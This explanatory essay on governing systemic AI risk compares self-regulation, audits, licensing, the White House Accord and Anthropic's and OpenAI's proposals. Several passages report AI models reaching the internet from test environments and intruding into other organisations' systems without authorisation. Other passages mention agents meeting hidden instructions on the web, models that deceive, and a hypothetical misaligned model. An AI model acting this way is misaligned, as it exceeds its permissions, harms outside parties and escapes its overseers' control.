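# Governing systemic risks from advanced AI: self-regulation, licensing and the regimes between them

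## What systemic AI risk is and what a regulator can do about it

The debate over governing advanced artificial intelligence is largely about who should decide whether a powerful AI system is safe enough to build, use and release. The companies that build the systems make most of those decisions today. Some critics would give the decision to a government agency, to an industry body under public supervision, or to courts and insurers after harm occurs. Others want governments to agree on a limit to AI capability and not allow development beyond it. People also disagree about what kind of harm to expect. There are established remedies for faulty products that injure their buyers. But companies increasingly deploy AI as many connected agents, whose interactions may cause serious harm even when each agent works roughly as its maker intended.

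### Models, agents and networks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question. Its developer makes it in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

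An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often dealing with other systems. If a customer wants a cheap flight, a chatbot suggests where to look, while an agent searches, compares fares, pays and files the receipt.

Agents can form a network without anyone designing it. Two firms' purchasing agents may rely on the same payment service, so that one outage stops both. When agents bid for the same shares, each bid moves the price that the others see. A coding agent may publish a software package that other agents install. An agent that reads the web will eventually read something that another agent wrote, which may contain hidden instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents alter the infrastructure they share by filling and modifying the registries, marketplaces and tools that other agents depend on.

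Agents can also be linked less visibly, through their underlying models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different firms may converge on similar strategies without collusion, because their developers used similar models and overlapping data. Human behaviour can also be correlated without coordination, as when depositors empty a bank without conspiring, so the paper goes too far when it says that people's behaviour is correlated only by intention. Its point about agents still holds.

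### Systemic, emergent and severe risk

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide across a connected system, so that the total harm far exceeds the harm from any single failure. In a regional power cut, for example, one overloaded line trips, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, and they trip too.

Emergent risk comes from the interaction of parts and does not show up in any part on its own. For example, a traffic jam can form on a busy motorway without an accident. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and half a mile back the traffic stops, even though nothing is wrong with any car or driver.

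The severity of a risk is only how bad the harm would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. A house fire that starts from a faulty heater and stays in one house is severe for the family that lives there, but it is neither systemic nor emergent. A motorway jam is emergent but usually mild. The AI risks that worry people most would be systemic, emergent and severe at once, and a rule that works against one of these properties may do nothing about another.

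Some arithmetic shows why the systemic part needs separate treatment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) adapts a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the money it would then lose and by the amount outstanding. For a single agent the equivalent is:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

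The blast radius is the extent of what the action can reach. The formula works well enough for one agent. If a thousand agents each have a one per cent chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten fail per day, whether or not their failures are connected. If they fail independently, the chance of more than thirty failures on the same day is below one in a million. If they all run on one model and fail only when that model fails, all thousand fail together on one day in a hundred, on average, and none fail on the other days. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An inspector who examines the agents one at a time finds the same one per cent chance of failure in both cases.

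### What finance and the EU AI Act mean by the term

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from banking. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects the main definitions, including three that concern connections within a system. Kaufman and Scott, in one of the most cited, call it the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than one of its components. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz (2008) described an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex systems, speaks of interdependent, cascading failures in a network.

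The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under *Article 3*, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of firms that build products on a model. *Article 51* applies this definition to individual models. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

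The two meanings only partly overlap. If a hundred thousand purchasing agents running on the same cheap, old model all left a market at once, the event would fit Schwarcz's meaning but not the Act's, because the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models. Conversely, a frontier model that gives one person much better help in making a chemical weapon fits the Act's meaning, even though the harm doesn't require a chain of institutions to fail.

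Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some regret, that "specific" is best read as a matter of degree, so that a risk counts if the most advanced models make it markedly greater than lesser models do. On this reading, a harm that older models cause just as readily does not count, however widespread it is. A model can also drop out of the systemic-risk category when rivals overtake it, even though its users and its dangers have not changed.

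Their alternative has four criteria: the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures cascade. They look for such risks at four levels: a single model that everybody uses, several models that fail in the same way, models inside large online platforms, and models inside institutions such as banks and police forces. This approach is closer to the financial meaning of systemic risk and better suited to networks of agents. It is also very broad, since they count both AI's environmental footprint and chatbots' false statements as systemic risks, and neither closely resembles a chain of bank failures.

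The Act's drafters also had a practical reason for choosing a narrower test. An official can serve a notice on a model's provider, but a network usually has no provider. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit duties to certain models, for clarity or to spare small firms, as long as they do not assume that this limit shows where the danger lies. The Act does take some account of agents, since the European Commission treats a model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can decide a designation. Still, anyone who uses "systemic risk" in the Act's sense needs to name the Act.

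### Why a developer bears only part of a large loss

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. Factory smoke is the textbook case, since it harms the neighbours and neither the factory's owner nor its customers pay for that harm. With AI, the loss could also be larger than the company responsible is worth. Company law generally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, so the company could not pay for all of it.

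Consider a hypothetical failure that would cost society $5 trillion, caused by a developer worth $500 billion. A $10 billion safety measure would cut the chance of the failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The measure is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected loss by 1 per cent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. But the developer's owners can lose at most $500 billion, so it reduces their expected loss by at most $5 billion. If they care only about money, they will not pay for it. In general, a measure that lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp is worth Δp × L to society, but at most Δp × min(L, W) to the owners of a company worth W.

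In practice the developer's share may be even smaller, because payment cannot undo a death and because a victim will struggle to prove whose agent caused what when the harm comes from several companies' agents.

Two considerations weaken this argument. Developers have reasons to be careful that the calculation omits, including their reputation, the views of their staff and their executives' own exposure to the harm. Developers also capture only part of the benefit they create. A company that helps to find a new drug, for example, earns only a fraction of what the drug is worth to patients. A regulator who counts the harms to others but not the benefits will restrict development too much. The gap between private and social loss is a good reason to intervene, but it does not determine which instrument to use.

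### The instruments, from promises to prohibition

The table lists the main instruments roughly in order of how much power they give the state. "Refusal" means that the developer refuses to cooperate or, where an instrument requires approval, that the approver withholds it.

| Instrument | Who decides | When | Who bears the burden of proof | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The company | Whenever it chooses | Critics, who must persuade the company or the public | Embarrassment, perhaps lost customers |
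| Disclosure | The company, though the law fixes what it must publish | At release, at set intervals or after an incident | The company must report; outsiders must spot the danger | A fine for silence; the model stays on sale |
| Registration | The company, though an agency keeps the list | Usually before the activity starts | The company supplies facts; the agency must find grounds to act | A penalty for operating off the register |
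| Audit | An outside examiner gives an opinion; the company or an agency acts on it | At set intervals or before release | The company must satisfy the examiner | Depends on the law: publicity, an order to fix the fault, or nothing |
| Liability | A court | Normally after harm | Usually the injured party | The court orders payment and can seize assets |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, which a public agency can overrule | Before and after release | The member company, under the body's rules | A fine, suspension or expulsion, with legal force |
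| Licensing | A public authority | Before the activity | The applicant | The activity stays illegal |
| Prohibition | The legislature, or states by treaty | In advance, for a whole class of activity | Whoever wants the ban lifted | There is nothing to apply for; going ahead brings penalties |

Licensing requires more than registration, though the two are easy to confuse. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, define a licence as permission to do what the law otherwise prohibits, which an authority grants after substantial review. They liken registration to ticking a box, so that the government knows who is doing what and can respond when something goes wrong. A vaccine maker in the United States needs a licence in this sense. It must submit its laboratory and clinical studies, wait for the Food and Drug Administration to review them and, in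 some cases, admit inspectors. A licence also carries a continuing threat of revocation. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) records Senator Lindsey Graham's support for "an agency that issues a license and can take it away".

An instrument's name may not show how strict it is, however. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves them, so this is in effect licensing. A licence granted to every applicant restrains companies less than a strict audit does. Weak instruments can still change behaviour. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration became compulsory. Legislatures often combine instruments, and a licensing law will normally include disclosure and audits.

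The burden of proof matters because evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive. When nobody can show that a model is either dangerous or safe, the party that bears the burden loses. Liability alone lets the developer keep selling the model, at the risk that it is dangerous, while licensing keeps it off the market until the developer shows that it is safe, even if it is harmless. Which mistake is worse depends on how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what benefits the public would miss in the meantime.

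### Company, model or use

After choosing a regulatory instrument, a legislature must still decide what it applies to. A rule about the company might require checks on staff, or a risk officer who reports to the board. A rule about the training run might require a risk assessment before the computation starts. Rules about the model concern the finished product and its measured capabilities. Rules can also cover internal deployment, which is use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Rules about release cover making the model available to outsiders, which nobody can undo for an open-weight model because anyone can download its trained parameters. Rules about use apply to the organization using the model, such as a bank or hospital.

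The choice determines which dangers arise before the rule applies. A licence required only for release does not cover a model stolen from the laboratory, or one the developer never meant to release. Guha and colleagues report that these worries motivate proposals to license development itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets. They also imagine a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, that is assigned to guard the company's computers or build its own successor.

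Most proposals for regulating frontier AI have used a model's training computation to determine who the law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of at least $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained with heavy reinforcement learning. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also improve when they have more computation to "think" with after training, which a training threshold does not count. It is also not obvious why a few hundred small models working in parallel should be less dangerous than one large one.

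Events have since strengthened this criticism. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models if used alone. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. This still uses training compute as a proxy for capability, so further gains in efficiency will make the new threshold less reliable too.

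Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate at the level of the company. In their illustration, duties apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug stays the same once it has left the factory. A spending test is easy to apply to today's leading developers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The figure was $433 million for the whole of 2023, so the same test might have missed Anthropic then. Firms might also split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid the test, though courts have long experience of disregarding such arrangements.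 Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a harder objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to it.

Regulating the use of AI can be the most intrusive option, even though it seems to burden developers less. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, credit and other services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Users would also struggle to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

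Each choice leaves a gap for networks of agents. A company-wide regime lets a regulator examine all of one developer's models together, including when a capable agent works with a weaker model that holds dangerous biological data. That regime alone does not cover a marketplace where agents from forty companies trade and no company is in charge. Regulators would also need a rule for the marketplace's operator or for the firms that send agents into it, which would bring back regulation of use in a narrower form.

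## The case for self-regulation

Under self-regulation, companies set, apply and enforce their own safety rules, alone or through an industry body, with no legal duty to do so. Developers already make most of the decisions about frontier models, and defenders of self-regulation would largely leave those decisions to them. Most of these defenders accept that AI carries risks, but they think that the company that builds a model is better placed than an official to find its faults, and that making companies ask permission first would do more harm than good.

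### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, has made this case for much of his long career. He argues for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to create new things without prior approval, while the law deals with abuses as they appear. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, or the "mother, may I" approach. His *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (R Street Institute, 2023) says that precaution treats a new algorithm as guilty until proven innocent, whereas permissionless innovation presumes it innocent.

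This claim is about who bears the burden of proof, and Thierer allows exceptions. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes a choice between initial legal defaults, with many hybrids in between. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". Much depends on that exception. A model that can find and exploit security holes across the digital economy looks like a concrete threat, but somebody has to decide whether it is one.

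Thierer would give the government a substantial role. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, praised America's "try-first" philosophy over Europe's "regulate-first" one, but also told Congress that NIST, a federal standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety of frontier models. In June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Thierer and Neil Chilson, a frequent co-author, responded in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* by asking Congress for a statutory framework for frontier safety, with clear standards. They disagree with advocates of licensing mainly about whether models should need approval before release.

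The US administration has also preferred to work with companies, though not consistently. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary of a White House proposal, lists innovation without new regulatory bodies among the proposal's aims. Yet in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove advanced models safe before release, as drug makers do with drugs. The White House soon softened his suggestion. Trump then planned to sign an order creating a voluntary review of models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report that a few last-minute calls stopped the order, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority. The White House released a version of it on 2 June, ten days before imposing the export controls.

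### The argument in steps

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published a reply to Hassett's idea. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) starts from the premise that developers know most about their own models. Anthropic's in-house tests found that its Mythos model could identify and exploit weaknesses in software throughout the economy. Although no law required it to, Anthropic held the model back from the public and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could improve their defences. This example supports Lyons's argument well because most of the damage would have fallen on people outside Anthropic, but it is one decision by one company. Developers' knowledge also helps only if managers act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)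 cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Lyons adds that officials could not certify a model. A drug's chemistry is fixed and researchers can measure its risks, while a model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters over a nearly infinite range of inputs. Carpenter (2024) sees some of the same difficulties, including deep uncertainty about the harms and the problem of defining the product. But if developers cannot predict their models' failures, as Lyons maintains, their assurances deserve limited confidence too. Their knowledge is a reason to have them do much of the testing, but it does not settle who should decide when the tests are inconclusive.

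Supporters of self-regulation also say that rules written now would lock today's mistakes into law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. California's SB 1047 supports the point, because its compute threshold soon looked out of date. Chilson and Thierer warn in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that a formal audit could be obsolete before the auditor finished it, because developers update some systems weekly or even daily. These arguments are stronger against detailed technical rules than against a general duty to keep a model secure, which leaves the method to the company.

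Defenders of self-regulation expect self-interest to put pressure on developers in place of a regulator. A bank will not trust its accounts to an agent that loses money, and investors may avoid a developer whose models break into other people's computers. But outsiders can punish only the failures they hear about, and a company that regulates itself largely decides what to disclose.

Existing law should handle much of what the market misses. Chilson and Thierer point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can remove unsafe products from sale, while the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive practices, including algorithmic ones. The United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software. AI poses different dangers in policing than in video games, and the officials who understand each field already work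 in different agencies. This argument is persuasive for AI inside a product that some agency oversees, but much less so for a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, or for a large group of AI agents from different firms. Chilson and Thierer accept that regulators should give priority to high risks that neither industry norms nor existing agencies address well, and both cases may qualify.

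Delaying approval also does harm. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Chilson and Thierer give the example of beta blockers, a common treatment for blood pressure problems. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths each year. Officials are slow to approve drugs partly because they get blamed when an approved drug does harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. Holding back an AI model that speeds up diagnosis or drug discovery could also lead to deaths.

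Chilson and Thierer overreach when they compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many models last. The manufacturer's research and trials take up most of those years, not the agency's review. People waiting for a new model can also keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference in benefits between the two. If the new model would add $10 billion of benefits a month, a three-month review would cost $30 billion. If the model could cause a $5 trillion disaster, that review would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of the disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. For a model that could do no such damage, the same review would probably be a waste.

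The last step in the argument is that many developers trying different methods will find good practice sooner than one regulator will. Lyons claims, more cautiously, that litigation reveals which designs cause injury and that industry standards emerge from the results. Lyons concedes that this process is slower and messier than licensing but thinks it adapts better. Licensing could also reduce the number of developers, since OpenAI or Anthropic can afford compliance costs that would deter a start-up. Variety also helps limit systemic risk, because developers using different tests are less likely to all miss the same danger than developers using a single set prescribed by a regulator. But learning from failure works only if the failures are small enough to survive.

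### Safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

A self-regulating developer usually sets out its rules in a safety framework, a public document that states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Some laws now require large developers to publish frameworks, but the developers still write most of the contents.

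Under most frameworks, the developer chooses which dangers to track, usually including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and sets a capability threshold for each. One threshold might be the point at which a model could help a person with basic scientific training make a dangerous pathogen. The developer also sets out when it will test for each capability. In one type of test, volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some with only the internet, and the developer compares the results. A model may improve between tests, and testers may fail to bring out everything it can do, so a careful developer acts on warning signs well below the threshold.

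The framework also sets out what happens once a model reaches a threshold. The developer may have to protect the model's parameters from theft, block certain requests or restrict the model to vetted customers. If those safeguards are not ready, the framework may call for the developer to delay release or halt training. Some developers also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other provisions name who makes the decision and explain how the company can amend the framework, which means it can move a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Judging whether companies keep such promises under competition requires evidence beyond the frameworks themselves.

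Developers compare their methods through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. It publishes guidance on testing and risk management, supports safety research and helps members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It has no legal power to fine a member or stop a release, and giving it that power would take a statute. Its role has nevertheless grown. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the White House's AI task force will now use the Forum to communicate with the six companies in its voluntary safety agreement. Microsoft helped found the Forum but is not one of the six.

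### The White House Accord

President Trump and the six companies signed that agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later reports name Musk's company as SpaceX. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organizations' systems without authorization.

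The Accord calls for four layers of control but originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed the first dates with the task force on 3 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) sets out the timetable, and The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of the year.

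| Layer in the Accord | What the companies agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and stop them from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process and roadmaps by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover, and when they must be fully in place |
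| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | When the team must complete its first check |
| An external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what independence requires, and when the audit must be complete |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet, or finds a breach |

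The wording on the board committee is weaker than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but "will aim" to have the committee meet.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the agreement leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

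The Accord sets no clear penalty for a company that misses a date. In October the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The government can apply pressure in other ways. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the export controls in June turned a nominally voluntary review into "a licensing system in disguise". The companies may therefore have signed a voluntary agreement with the threat of compulsion in mind. If they comply, that makes it harder to credit self-regulation alone.

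The gap concerning auditors is easier to fix. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might agree to examine only a narrow set of risks, or review controls that it helped to design, and still issue a favourable report. Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work independently reviewed. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from such rules, but the Accord does leave these questions unanswered.

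### Harm to outsiders

Self-regulation works best when the people a product might harm can take their business elsewhere. Harm to anyone else is an externality, which market prices do not reflect on their own. For example, a purchasing agent's customer has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

Lyons replies that reputation and litigation also make developers take account of outsiders. This is true for many harms. Suppose an agent from a developer worth $500 billion damages a hospital's records and causes $1 billion of losses. The hospital sues and recovers the full amount, and alarmed customers cancel contracts that would have earned the developer another $3 billion in profit. The owners lose $4 billion over a $1 billion harm, so they have ample reason to prevent it. The argument holds when the harm is discovered quickly, the victim can trace it to a company, and the company can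 pay. Break-ins to other firms' networks, leaks of personal data and faulty software will often meet those conditions.

The argument that reputation disciplines developers fails for losses larger than the developer is worth. Reputation is part of a company's value, so owners who have already lost everything in court have nothing more to lose from a damaged reputation. The argument is also weak for harm that is irreversible or that nobody can trace to one company's agent.

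Reputation can even add to systemic risk. If customers each choose the model with the best safety record, they may all end up depending on the same one, and a fault in it could disrupt all of them at once. The choice is sensible for each customer, who has little reason to pay more for a different model to protect the others.

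## The case for state licensing

Supporters of licensing focus on the harms that self-regulation handles worst: losses larger than the developer is worth, irreversible damage, and injuries to people who never chose to deal with the developer. They argue that someone outside the company must be able to block a model that poses such risks before it goes into use.

### Why approval would have to come first

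In 1938 the US Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, in response to a mass poisoning the year before. S.E. Massengill had sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug. The inspectors could find the remaining bottles, but officials have no comparable way to retrieve a model's parameters once a thief copies them or a developer publishes them. A court could order the developer to pay damages, but no amount would restore the victims of an engineered disease.

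Competition may also keep developers from being as careful as they want to be. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three months testing a model. Testing costs $200 million, and skipping it adds $500 million to a developer's own expected losses from accidents, so both would be better off if both tested than if neither did. But if only one tests, the other reaches the market first and takes $3 billion of its rival's business. Each does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, so neither tests. A legal duty to test removes the advantage of skipping, though only for developers subject to the law. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, expect common rules across countries to matter far more for AI than for medicines. They also point out that Europe, long the laxer drug regulator, moved towards American standards rather than the reverse.

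The remaining argument is the moral one that whoever imposes a danger on others should have to show that it is safe. Someone who wants to store explosives beside a school has to prove the store is safe, rather than leaving parents to prove it isn't. The developer of a dangerous model likewise exposes people who have not agreed to the risk and will not share the profits. This principle needs limits, since drivers impose small risks on strangers every day without asking, and the public benefits from AI as well as bearing its dangers. It is most convincing when the possible harm is very large, and somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

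### From the Senate hearings to Anthropic's framework

Licensing of frontier AI gained prominent American supporters in 2023. As *Certified Safe* records, Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, told a Senate committee that "we need a licensing regime", and OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported licensing in Senate testimony. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers if they managed risks, tested models before deployment, governed their data and reported harmful incidents. Under their proposal, the regulator could audit any applicant.

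Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early argument that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, a deployed model is hard to control, and capabilities spread quickly. It argues that self-regulation would help develop standards but would probably not be enough to enforce them.

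Anderljung and colleagues considered two licences. For a deployment licence, the developer would show that it had met a set of safety standards, much as in drug approval. A development licence would apply earlier, to address the risks of theft and internal use before release. This earlier licence has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess security risks and admit inspectors. But Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm that other rules could not handle, and they doubted that the models of 2023 met that standard.

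Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held a similar view for some time. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers, so the company supported disclosure laws instead. The essay argues that the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview have settled the matter. Amodei now wants frontier models to be tested and audited as aircraft are, with their release "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting to lock in its own dominance.

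The details are in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which appeared with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It addresses four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and, with each significant release, a system card describing the model's abilities and test results. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, work with the most capable models and publish an opinion on the developer's risk assessment. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

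The agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options for legislators, along with possible limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy or barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

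This framework is not strictly licensing, because a developer whose reports and evaluations are in order can release a model without anyone's permission. To bring it closer to Amodei's comparison with aircraft, a legislature would have to bar the sale of any covered model until the evaluator has reported and the agency has agreed. The framework also regulates internal deployment less strictly than release. Risk reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, and security duties extend to the whole development environment, but a developer needs no approval to train a model or use it internally.

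### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would also require tests of the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would evaluate these models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would then decide whether to release the model.

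| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Main evaluator | An independent organization, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI |
| Power over release | An agency or court could block further releases and restrict existing models | None; the developer publishes the findings and its response |
| Evaluator runs out of time | A ground for blocking | The developer may release without penalty |
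| Models used internally | Covered in risk reports if substantially riskier than public ones | Covered in periodic outside assessments |
| State laws on the same risks | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong | Give way to a comprehensive federal law |

The third row shows the sharpest disagreement. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, objects that OpenAI's rule would bind least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Early American drug law had a similar weakness. The 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Unlike CAISI, however, the FDA had the power to refuse approval even in 1938.

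OpenAI's design avoids giving one official control over what a company may publish, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. Publicity before release and liability afterwards may be enough for most risks, but they are poorly suited to the catastrophes that the blueprint is mainly about. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says that CAISI could shift frontier safety "toward preventing harm before it occurs". But an evaluator that can only advise depends on the developer to act on its advice to prevent harm.

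### One model from notice to revocation

Northgate, an imaginary developer, plans to train Heron, a model that will run purchasing and coding agents for businesses. Heron and its numbers are also imaginary, but most of the steps below come from *Certified Safe*, which adapts the procedure for certifying aircraft.

Three months before training, Northgate notifies the agency of its timetable, the capabilities it expects and its protections against theft. Inspectors find that a single employee could copy Heron's parameters unobserved. Northgate fixes this and receives authorization to train. During training it tests intermediate versions and compares them with its forecast. Halfway through, Heron is much better at finding software flaws than Northgate predicted, so the agency adds a requirement about cyberattacks. Northgate and the agency use the remaining weeks to agree on what Northgate must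 demonstrate and which experiments would do so.

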